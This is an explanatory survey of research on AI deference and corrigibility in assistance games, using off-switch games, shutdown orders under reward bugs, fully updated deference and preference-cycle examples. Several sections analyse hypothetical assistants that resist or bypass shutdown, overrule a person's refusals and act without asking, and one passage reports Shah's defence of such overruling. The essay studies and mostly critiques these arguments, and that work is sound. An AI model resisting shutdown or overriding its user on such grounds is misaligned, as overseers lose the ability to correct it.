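*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied deference under wrong models soon after the off-switch game appeared. In its setup, a person gives the assistant an order in every round, and the assistant learns about θ from the orders and decides whether to follow each one. The paper measured the assistant's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward it earns on average by using its own judgement than by always obeying.

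If the assistant's model is correct, its best strategy is to take the action with the highest utility under its average estimate of θ. This strategy provably never does worse on average than blind obedience, and the two coincide only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more the assistant eventually gains by disobeying. As it learns, its obedience falls until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

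The simulations then tested an assistant with a wrong model. The person's reward was a weighted sum of ten features of each action, and she chose among ten actions with Boltzmann noise. The assistant used the single most likely value of θ.

- An assistant whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and it still ended up with the largest possible autonomy advantage.
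- An assistant whose model lacked some of the features was less obedient than it should have been. Its autonomy advantage could be negative, which means that the person would have done better if it had simply obeyed.
- An assistant that misjudged how noisy she was took the same actions as before, because the error rescaled its estimate of θ without changing which action came out best.

A preference cycle is like a missing feature because in both cases no θ in the model describes the person. Suppose she is offered restaurants A, B and C two at a time, with each pair equally common, and tells the assistant which one she wants. An assistant that has learned to rank A first, C second and B third follows 80% of her orders between A and B, but only 20% for each of the other two pairs. It obeys 40% of her orders overall, although it expects to agree with her about 58% of the time.

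Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err towards models with too many features. This helps if the larger model includes the person's true θ, but a model that scores each restaurant on its own features can't represent cyclic preferences, however many features it has.

They also proposed a test for missing features, based on their proof that an assistant using the most likely θ will follow the first order it receives if any θ makes that order the best one. The assistant obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulations) and checks whether it would have followed each order had it been the only evidence. If it would have refused too many, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

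The test would never detect a preference cycle among three restaurants. Some scores rank A above C and others rank C above A, so the assistant would follow any single order the person gives. The inconsistency appears only when the assistant considers several orders together.

### Shutdown orders and a wrong reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the assistant's reward function contains a programming error. In its basic game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky route is worth 2 to the person if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe route is worth 1 in both cases. There is a 10% chance that someone has reversed a sign in the assistant's code, so that it values the risky route at 54 when θ is 1. The assistant doesn't know this might have happened.

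In the 5% of cases where θ is 1 and the sign is wrong, the assistant takes the risky route whatever the person orders. Those cases alone contribute −2.5 to her expected result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, her expected result is negative whatever she does.

Letting her order a shutdown does not help if the assistant can ignore the order, because a faulty assistant expects 54 from continuing and so carries on. If the designers hard-code the assistant to obey, she can secure 0.9 on average by recommending the safe route and then ordering a shutdown if the assistant goes the wrong way.

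This protection fails if the assistant can bypass the point where she can order it to shut down. Carey tried two fixes. The first gives the assistant a large reward for shutting down, but then even a working assistant shuts itself down, which is of no use to her. The second gives it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected. This removes the motive for the bypass only if bypassing leaves the assistant worse off, and even a trivial gain restores the motive.

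Carey explains that the earlier theorems assume the assistant has the correct posterior over θ. An assistant with the wrong reward function lacks that posterior, and further orders will not correct it. He considers some error of this kind realistic to expect, since designers would have to rely on approximations and could not foresee everything that matters. A shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, checked piece of code needs far less to go right than one that depends on the whole prior and reward function.

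Carey chose his numbers to illustrate a point, so they do not indicate how large the losses would be in practice. But his argument for a separate shutdown mechanism also covers artifacts, which can arise without a programming error. The restaurant assistant's code works as its designers intended, but the assistant still has the weakness that concerned him, because it decides whether to obey using the same learned scores that are in doubt.

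### When the assistant has learned all it can

A related objection concerns assistants that learn without any obvious error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty about what people want gives an AI system only a temporary reason to accept being shut down. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began.

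Arbital's example has three candidate utility functions. The system is pursuing the first when it sees its programmers approach the off switch. It infers that the first is wrong and that either the second or the third is right, but it cannot tell which. A compromise between the two would achieve 4 points under either. If the system shuts down, the programmers, who know which function is right, would achieve 6, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the system could achieve 9 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it learns which function is right, and then pursuing that one. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

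The off-switch game does not include this option, because the person's answer is the assistant's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that an assistant with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Arbital also considers giving the system uncertainty that no observation could remove. But the system defers only if it believes that what people do depends on which utility function is right, and in that case it can learn from watching them. Without that belief, it has nothing to gain by letting them decide. In the off-switch game, this means that the human's chance of approving no longer rises with U, so Δ cannot be positive. The system then averages over the possible utility functions and behaves as if it had a single fixed one.

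Defenders of assistance games answer that this is an objection to wrong priors. If the candidates include the person's true utility function and the assistant has learned it correctly, then the assistant correctly predicts that it can do better than she can. They argue that the only real danger is that it has learned the wrong function, which designers can guard against by including more candidates.

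That answer assumes that there is a true function to include. A person whose choices form a cycle has no such function, however many candidates designers add. The assistant still grows confident in the best-fitting parameter, and it stops deferring once it is confident enough. An assistant that works from a single best estimate is that confident from the start, which is why the one in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations never deferred.

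### Whether the assistant is right to overrule her

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has defended the idea that a well-aligned assistant may refuse to be switched off. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the child will not grant the wish. Similarly, an assistant that understands what a person wants may be right to overrule her when she makes a mistake. Shah also thinks it acceptable for such an assistant to eventually maximise a fixed reward. People fear fixed rewards because they expect designers to get them wrong, but an assistant has good reason to gather a great deal of information before settling on one. If it had billions of years ahead of it, it could sensibly spend a thousand years learning one important fact about what people want.

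Shah makes this claim for assistants with the right model of how people behave and the right set of possible rewards. He says that nobody knows how to specify these, and that a slightly wrong model of behaviour might leave little margin for safety. His reply is still important because he denies that deference is always good. For example, an assistant that pulls back an American visitor about to step in front of a London bus overrules her choice, but she would thank it.

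The parents and the assistant in the street are justified because they have grounds for their judgement apart from the choice in dispute. The parents know that the child needs them. The visitor wants to stay alive, and she stepped out because she looked the wrong way. The restaurant assistant has no such grounds for moving the booking to A. If it had asked twice as often about C and A, instead of about A and B, it would have learned that C was better than A and left the booking alone, even though the person and their choice rates were the same.

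Asking more questions in the same proportions would not help the assistant either, however many it asked, because the answers would only make it more certain of A. Other evidence, such as her reasons for refusing, could help, but a confident assistant expects to gain little by asking for them.

Whether moving the booking harms her depends on which of the three views of real preference applies to her.

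If she has a coherent ranking beneath her mistakes, the assistant could be right. But her choices fit the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally well, and the move benefits her only under the first. If all three are equally likely, the move has a two-in-three chance of making her worse off. Shah's reply holds if her ranking is A-B-C, but only by luck, because the assistant's preference for A came from the mix of questions.

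If her preferences don't rank A against C, neither moving the booking nor leaving it alone makes her worse off by her own standards. The assistant assumes that a refusal loses her 0.244, but if neither restaurant is better for her, she loses nothing. Without that loss, the assistant has no reason to prefer acting unasked. If it looks only at outcomes, it has no reason to defer either, since both restaurants are acceptable. The same reasoning applies to the choice between law and music.

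If she forms a preference only when someone asks, her refusal cannot be a mistake about a preference she already had. Moving the booking without asking does not go against what she wants, because she does not yet prefer either restaurant. But the original argument for deference fails too. In the off-switch game, asking is valuable because her answer gives the assistant information about U, and on this view there is no U to learn about. Anyone who still thinks the assistant should ask her needs another reason, for example that where she eats is her decision.

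## Ways to learn without a single fixed utility function

The restaurant assistant stops asking because it fits a utility function to choices that no utility function produces, and then treats the person's refusals as mistakes. Researchers have proposed avoiding this by having the assistant include the person's biases in its model, learn something other than one fixed utility function, or learn less when its model fits badly. As noted earlier, if the person can report that two options are incomparable, the assistant loses its reason to override her but doesn't gain a reason to ask. Most research on the other methods does not cover the off-switch game, so their effects on Δ are inferences from its formula, not published results.

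### Adding biases to the model

If a bias is systematic, the assistant can infer it together with the person's utility function. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward after a delay d in proportion to 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, she would have valued the same payments at about 3.2 and 3.4 and preferred the $110. No fixed ranking of the two payments fits both preferences, but one utility function with one value of k does.

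In their main example, a person walks to lunch in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She sets off towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who preferred the café but gave in to temptation might well take this route, whereas someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer.

The program by Evans and colleagues starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels for a person who may or may not foresee her own temptation. It then updates all of these together using Bayes' rule. After three walks, two of which end at the doughnut shop, it assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats her one visit to the café as noise.

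The program can also keep more than one explanation when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. For example, if the person takes a detour around the doughnut shop, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed.

Calling the doughnuts a temptation is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot infer such assumptions from behaviour. Many people seem to share this one. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people these routes, after earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the café, and the participants rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanations.

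A model of this kind can restore the incentive to ask only when it predicts that the person will answer reliably. Suppose the café is worth 1 more to her than doughnuts with probability 0.59, and 1 less with probability 0.41. If the assistant does nothing, she will eat doughnuts. Booking the café without asking is worth 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. If the assistant asks her in the morning and she answers according to her utility, asking is worth 0.59, so Δ = 0.41. If it asks at the door of the doughnut shop, where she would choose doughnuts either way, asking is worth nothing and Δ = −0.18. The assistant should ask early, and if it misses that chance, it has a reason to overrule her.

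### How accurate the model of a bias has to be

This repair requires designers to know which biases people have. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much that knowledge matters. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an assistant's guesses against it. In 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward parameters, they compared perfectly rational simulated people with ones who departed from rationality in one of eight ways, such as optimism or short-sightedness.

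An assistant that knew the bias often learned more from biased people than from rational ones. With enough observations, this happened for seven of the eight types of bias, at least at some strength. For example, a rational driver might merge into the same lane and stay there whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed might start to overtake, which reveals her preference. Ordinary Boltzmann noise helps in a similar way, because how often a person picks the worse option shows how close in value she finds the two options.

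When the assistant mistook a systematic bias for ordinary noise, however, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noise.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in the first theorem of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any set of observed actions, and any limit on how far the person's real behaviour may diverge from the model, they construct a person who stays within the limit. The squared distance between this person's true reward parameter and the learned one is more than half the largest possible in Θ.

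The proof relies on continuous actions, such as steering angles, and changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore think such cases are unlikely in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply to discrete choices, such as one between two restaurants.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under an added assumption. Let θ̃ be the parameter the assistant learns, θ* the one it would learn from the same data with the correct model, and D the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions at θ*. Then

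average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D.

The added assumption is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, but they found that many natural biases satisfy it. In their experiments, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

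This is encouraging for biases that researchers can describe well. It helps less with a preference cycle, because the theorem assumes that a true reward parameter exists. Even an error in the reward that has little effect on the person can determine whether the assistant consults her. After 100 questions about each pair of restaurants, for example, an estimated gap of more than about 0.013 was enough to make Δ negative.

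### Learning a spread of utilities

*Distributional Preference Learning* replaces each option's single score with a distribution of possible scores, to account for hidden context such as who is answering. A wide distribution suggests that an option's value depends on hidden context. A related statistic, r², estimates how much of the variation in utility the visible features explain.

A test of the method used a dataset that combined ratings of a chatbot's answers from raters told to favour helpful and honest answers and raters told to favour answers that refused harmful requests. The learner had no information about which instructions each rater had followed, but its distributions showed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising answers with a wide spread also made the learned model much less likely to give the higher score to answers obtained through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get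 around a chatbot's safety training.

This approach suits the person who cannot rank law against music, because the learner cannot see how she weighs her two utility functions on a given occasion. Suppose each job's score has a normal distribution, independent of the others. The following values fit all three of her choice rates:

| Job | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Law (A) | 0 | 0 |
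| Law with a raise (A⁺) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Music (B) | 0.5 | 0.56 |

A⁺ and music now tie on average, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model. The spread shows that her evaluations of music conflict, so a risk-averse assistant would choose A⁺.

The effect on deference depends on what the spread represents. Suppose the assistant is considering moving her from A to music. If her utility really varies between occasions and she knows it when she answers, asking is worth about 0.56 and moving her outright is worth 0.5, so Δ is about +0.06. If the assistant instead assumes that music is always worth 0.5 more and that she makes errors, asking is worth only 0.41, and Δ is −0.09. The first interpretation gives the assistant a reason to ask, but no number of forced choices can show that it is correct, because her answers are the same in both cases.

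Preference cycles remain a problem. If the distributions are normal and independent, the option with the higher average wins more than half the time, so the predicted majority choices cannot form a cycle. With equal numbers of questions about the three restaurants, the best fit gives two of them narrow distributions that reproduce the 80% rate between them. The third gets a distribution so wide that it wins about half its comparisons with each of the others. The fit is equally good whichever restaurant gets the wide distribution, so we can't learn anything about that restaurant from its spread.

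Distributions with other shapes can form cycles, as Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries do. But for three independent distributions, the rates around a cycle cannot all exceed about 62%, well below 80%.

### Keeping the cycle in the model

Another approach is to estimate preference cycles directly. Okahara and colleagues model the log-odds of choosing i over j as the difference between the two options' scores, plus a cyclic term, plus the effect of any known feature of the pair. The model's prior keeps the cyclic terms close to zero unless the data clearly require larger ones. If people choose consistently, the model behaves much like an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

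With enough answers about all three pairs of restaurants, the model learns equal scores and a cyclic term of about 1.39 for each pair. It then correctly predicts that the person will choose A over B 80% of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Asking about A and B twice as often no longer creates a false ranking, because the model can match each pair's rate separately. But if the assistant never asks about C and A, scores alone fit the data perfectly and the starting distribution favours them, so the model would probably still predict A over C.

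To show the uncertainty about the cycle, the method also outputs a probability that the choices are transitive, a ranking that groups options it cannot separate, and a graph of the pairwise preferences that the data support. Okahara and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on records of dominance contests between animals, so its performance on human choices is unknown.

The term for known features could help with framing, but it can also make a real cycle look like a framing effect. In the health plan example, preselecting one particular plan in each pair created an apparent cycle. If the designers record which plan was the default, the model fits the whole cycle as an effect of the default, which is correct in that case. It would fit the same effect for someone who ignored defaults but had a real cycle. To distinguish the two cases, the website would have to vary the default within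 each pair.

Better predictions do not restore deference. Suppose the person has a booking at A, and the assistant treats the log-odds in favour of C as the utility of moving her there. The move is worth 1.39 and the assistant expects her to approve it 80% of the time, so Δ ≈ 1.11 − 1.39 = −0.28, and it moves the booking without asking. By the same calculation, it then moves her from C to B and from B to A. She is back at A, but the assistant has counted a total gain of 4.16. An assistant that learns cyclic preferences therefore also needs a rule for choosing that doesn't add up pairwise gains.

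### Choosing by lottery

A learner can choose between options without giving them scores. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses the von Neumann winner, which economists call a maximal lottery. This is a random choice whose outcome the person prefers to any given alternative at least half the time, counting a tie as half. One always exists, even if the person's preferences form a cycle.

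For the restaurants, let a, b and c be the probabilities of picking A, B and C. She prefers the lottery's pick to A with probability

½a + 0.2b + 0.8c.

Since the three probabilities add up to one, this is at least ½ exactly when c ≥ b. The same calculation gives a ≥ c for alternative B, and b ≥ a for alternative C. All three conditions hold only if a = b = c = ⅓, so the lottery picks each restaurant a third of the time.

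If one option beats every other more than half the time, the lottery always picks it. It would always choose D, the restaurant that the person prefers to each of the others 90% of the time. In the example with three colours, it would choose blue, which won both its comparisons, while the Borda count chose red. The lottery depends only on the choice rate for each pair, so asking about one pair more often than another does not create a ranking, but the assistant needs an estimate for every pair that matters.

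Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that standard linear programming can find the lottery once the rates are known, and they show that some existing training methods for language models approximate it. Wang and colleagues show how to learn the lottery from comparisons when preferences depend only on the final outcome. Two copies of a learning algorithm each produce an outcome, and the copy whose outcome the person prefers receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. With enough rounds, their average behaviour approaches the von Neumann winner.

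The lottery can, oddly, favor the option that wins the fewest comparisons. In the earlier cycle, the person chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80%, and C over A 60%. The lottery picks A with probability 37.5%, B with 12.5% and C with 50%, even though C wins only 40% of its comparisons on average. C gets this weight because it beats A, while B, the only option that beats C, loses heavily to A.

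The lottery's guarantee also holds only before the draw. If the lottery picks A in the original restaurant cycle, the person would still choose C over A four times out of five. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend lotteries for groups whose members disagree, where randomising can be a fair compromise. The case for choosing one person's dinner at random is weaker, though some people like to randomise.

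Δ is undefined here because it subtracts one expected utility from another, and the lottery uses only preference rates. Applying the lottery to the off-switch game would require a new payoff. A natural candidate is the probability that the person prefers the result of one move to the result of another. Suppose she has a booking at C and the assistant could move it to A, leave it alone, or ask her. If the assistant asks, she ends up at A 20% of the time and at C 80% of the time.

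| How the assistant interprets her answer | Asking preferred to leaving the booking at C | Asking preferred to moving it to A |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy choice, unrelated to how she would compare the results | 44% | 74% |
| What she prefers on that occasion | 60% | 90% |

Under the first interpretation, leaving the booking alone beats asking, because the assistant counts her occasional approval of A as a probable mistake. Under the second, asking beats both alternatives. As with the spread of utilities, whether the assistant should defer depends on more than the lottery itself. It also depends on whether variation in her answers counts as error or as something she knows and the assistant does not.

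### Letting θ change between rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study online assistance games in which θ can change every round. In each round, the assistant responds to the person's action and then sees the reward. For example, the professor could use her first action to indicate which building she is teaching in that day, and the assistant could choose the nearest meeting place. Each day has its own utility function, so her changing preferences no longer look like indifference.

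The paper compares the total reward of the person and assistant with that of the best fixed pair of strategies chosen in hindsight. The person's strategy maps each θ to an action, and the assistant's maps each action to a response. The main guarantee is that over T rounds they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of this benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

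If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of strategy, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the shortfall per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the benchmark unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions about both players. The person has to follow an algorithm too, one that computes her strategy from the past values of θ. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, so someone must be able to measure how well the round went for the person. If it is unclear what she wants, it will often be unclear how to measure that.

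A changing θ also cannot explain every cycle. If she has a ranking in each round that does not depend on which pair the assistant offers, her choice rates must satisfy the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues tested. For the restaurants, the left side is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, above the maximum of 1, so her ranking must depend on the pair offered. If the assistant chooses the pair, her preferences respond to its actions, and the guarantee no longer applies because it requires the sequence of θ to be fixed before play begins.

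Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this requirement is necessary. In their example, the person has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the assistant scores 1 when it correctly identifies her preference. Over any series of rounds, at least one preference occurs no more than a third of the time, so a fixed code for the other two would have scored at least ⅔ per round on average. But if an opponent can choose each round's preference after seeing the earlier rounds, it can always find one that the assistant identifies with probability at most ½. The pair then scores at least ⅙ less per round than the best fixed code, however long it plays.

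With three preferences, ½ is more than 63% of ⅔, so this argument does not rule out the weaker target. With five preferences and four signals, the best fixed code earns at least 0.8, and 63% of that is just above ½, so even the weaker target is impossible to meet. The proof assumes the worst case, an opponent whose preferences change in order to defeat the assistant. Bob's preferences changed when he watched conspiracy theories, so a person like him might be easier to learn from than that opponent, though the paper offers no guarantee for him.

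If the changes are independent of the assistant, they can give it a lasting reason to defer. Suppose Alice's utility from a hotel varies between −40 and 60 from trip to trip, and she knows it each time. Δ for the next trip stays at 8, as in the original hotel example, however many trips Rob has observed. With a fixed θ, it would shrink as he learned. Variation isn't always enough, though. If Alice's utility varies between −10 and 90 and she answers with the same noise as in the earlier example, Rob still books without asking.

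### Learning less from behaviour that does not fit

The remaining approach keeps the ordinary utility function but has the assistant check whether the function explains what the person does. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed this for robot arms that people correct by pushing them (*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, 2018). Suppose the function includes the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from the person. She pushes the arm away from herself, which also moves it slightly closer to the table. An ordinary learner concludes that she wants it closer to the table, because the function allows no other explanation.

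The robot can notice the error by asking how much of the push was necessary. Bobu and colleagues estimate

β̂ = k / (2·(actual effort − least effort)),

where effort is the squared size of the push, the least effort is what she would have needed to produce the same change in the features the robot knows about, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. As a simplified example with k = 2, suppose she pushes down with force 3 and sideways with force 1. Her effort is 10, compared with the 9 needed to lower the arm, so β̂ = 1. If she pushes sideways with force 4 instead, her effort is 25 and β̂ is about 0.06. In that case she was probably not trying to lower the arm. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns something it knows about, and learns less when that probability is low.

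Twelve people then corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method brought its movements significantly closer to what people had asked for than ordinary learning did, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. The study was small and most participants had technical backgrounds, but it shows that the check works with real corrections.

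This approach does not give the robot the missing feature. When the robot treats a push as irrelevant, it keeps its previous objective and does not learn that the person wanted more distance. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), a later paper co-written by Andreea Bobu, lets people teach the robot a new feature when its existing features do not explain their corrections.

The assistant can detect a preference cycle by comparing predicted and observed choice rates. If it has asked about each pair of restaurants 100 times and its model gives them equal scores, the person should have chosen A over B about 50 times, give or take 5. She has chosen A 80 times, which is too many to plausibly be chance. This check fails if the assistant never asks her to choose between C and A.

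How the assistant responds to a poor fit determines whether it defers. If it concludes that the person chooses at random, it sets β to zero and expects her to approve any proposal half the time. It then avoids learning a false ranking from her answers, but it also learns nothing from her approval. Δ then equals −½·|E[U]|, which is never positive, so the assistant acts without asking whenever its other evidence favours a move.

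Milli and colleagues proposed the opposite response to missing features, which is that an assistant should keep obeying when it detects that its model is bad. Combined with a check on choice rates, that rule would stop the restaurant assistant from moving the booking after a refusal. The designers would have to impose the rule from outside, because the Δ the assistant calculates from its faulty model can still favour acting alone.
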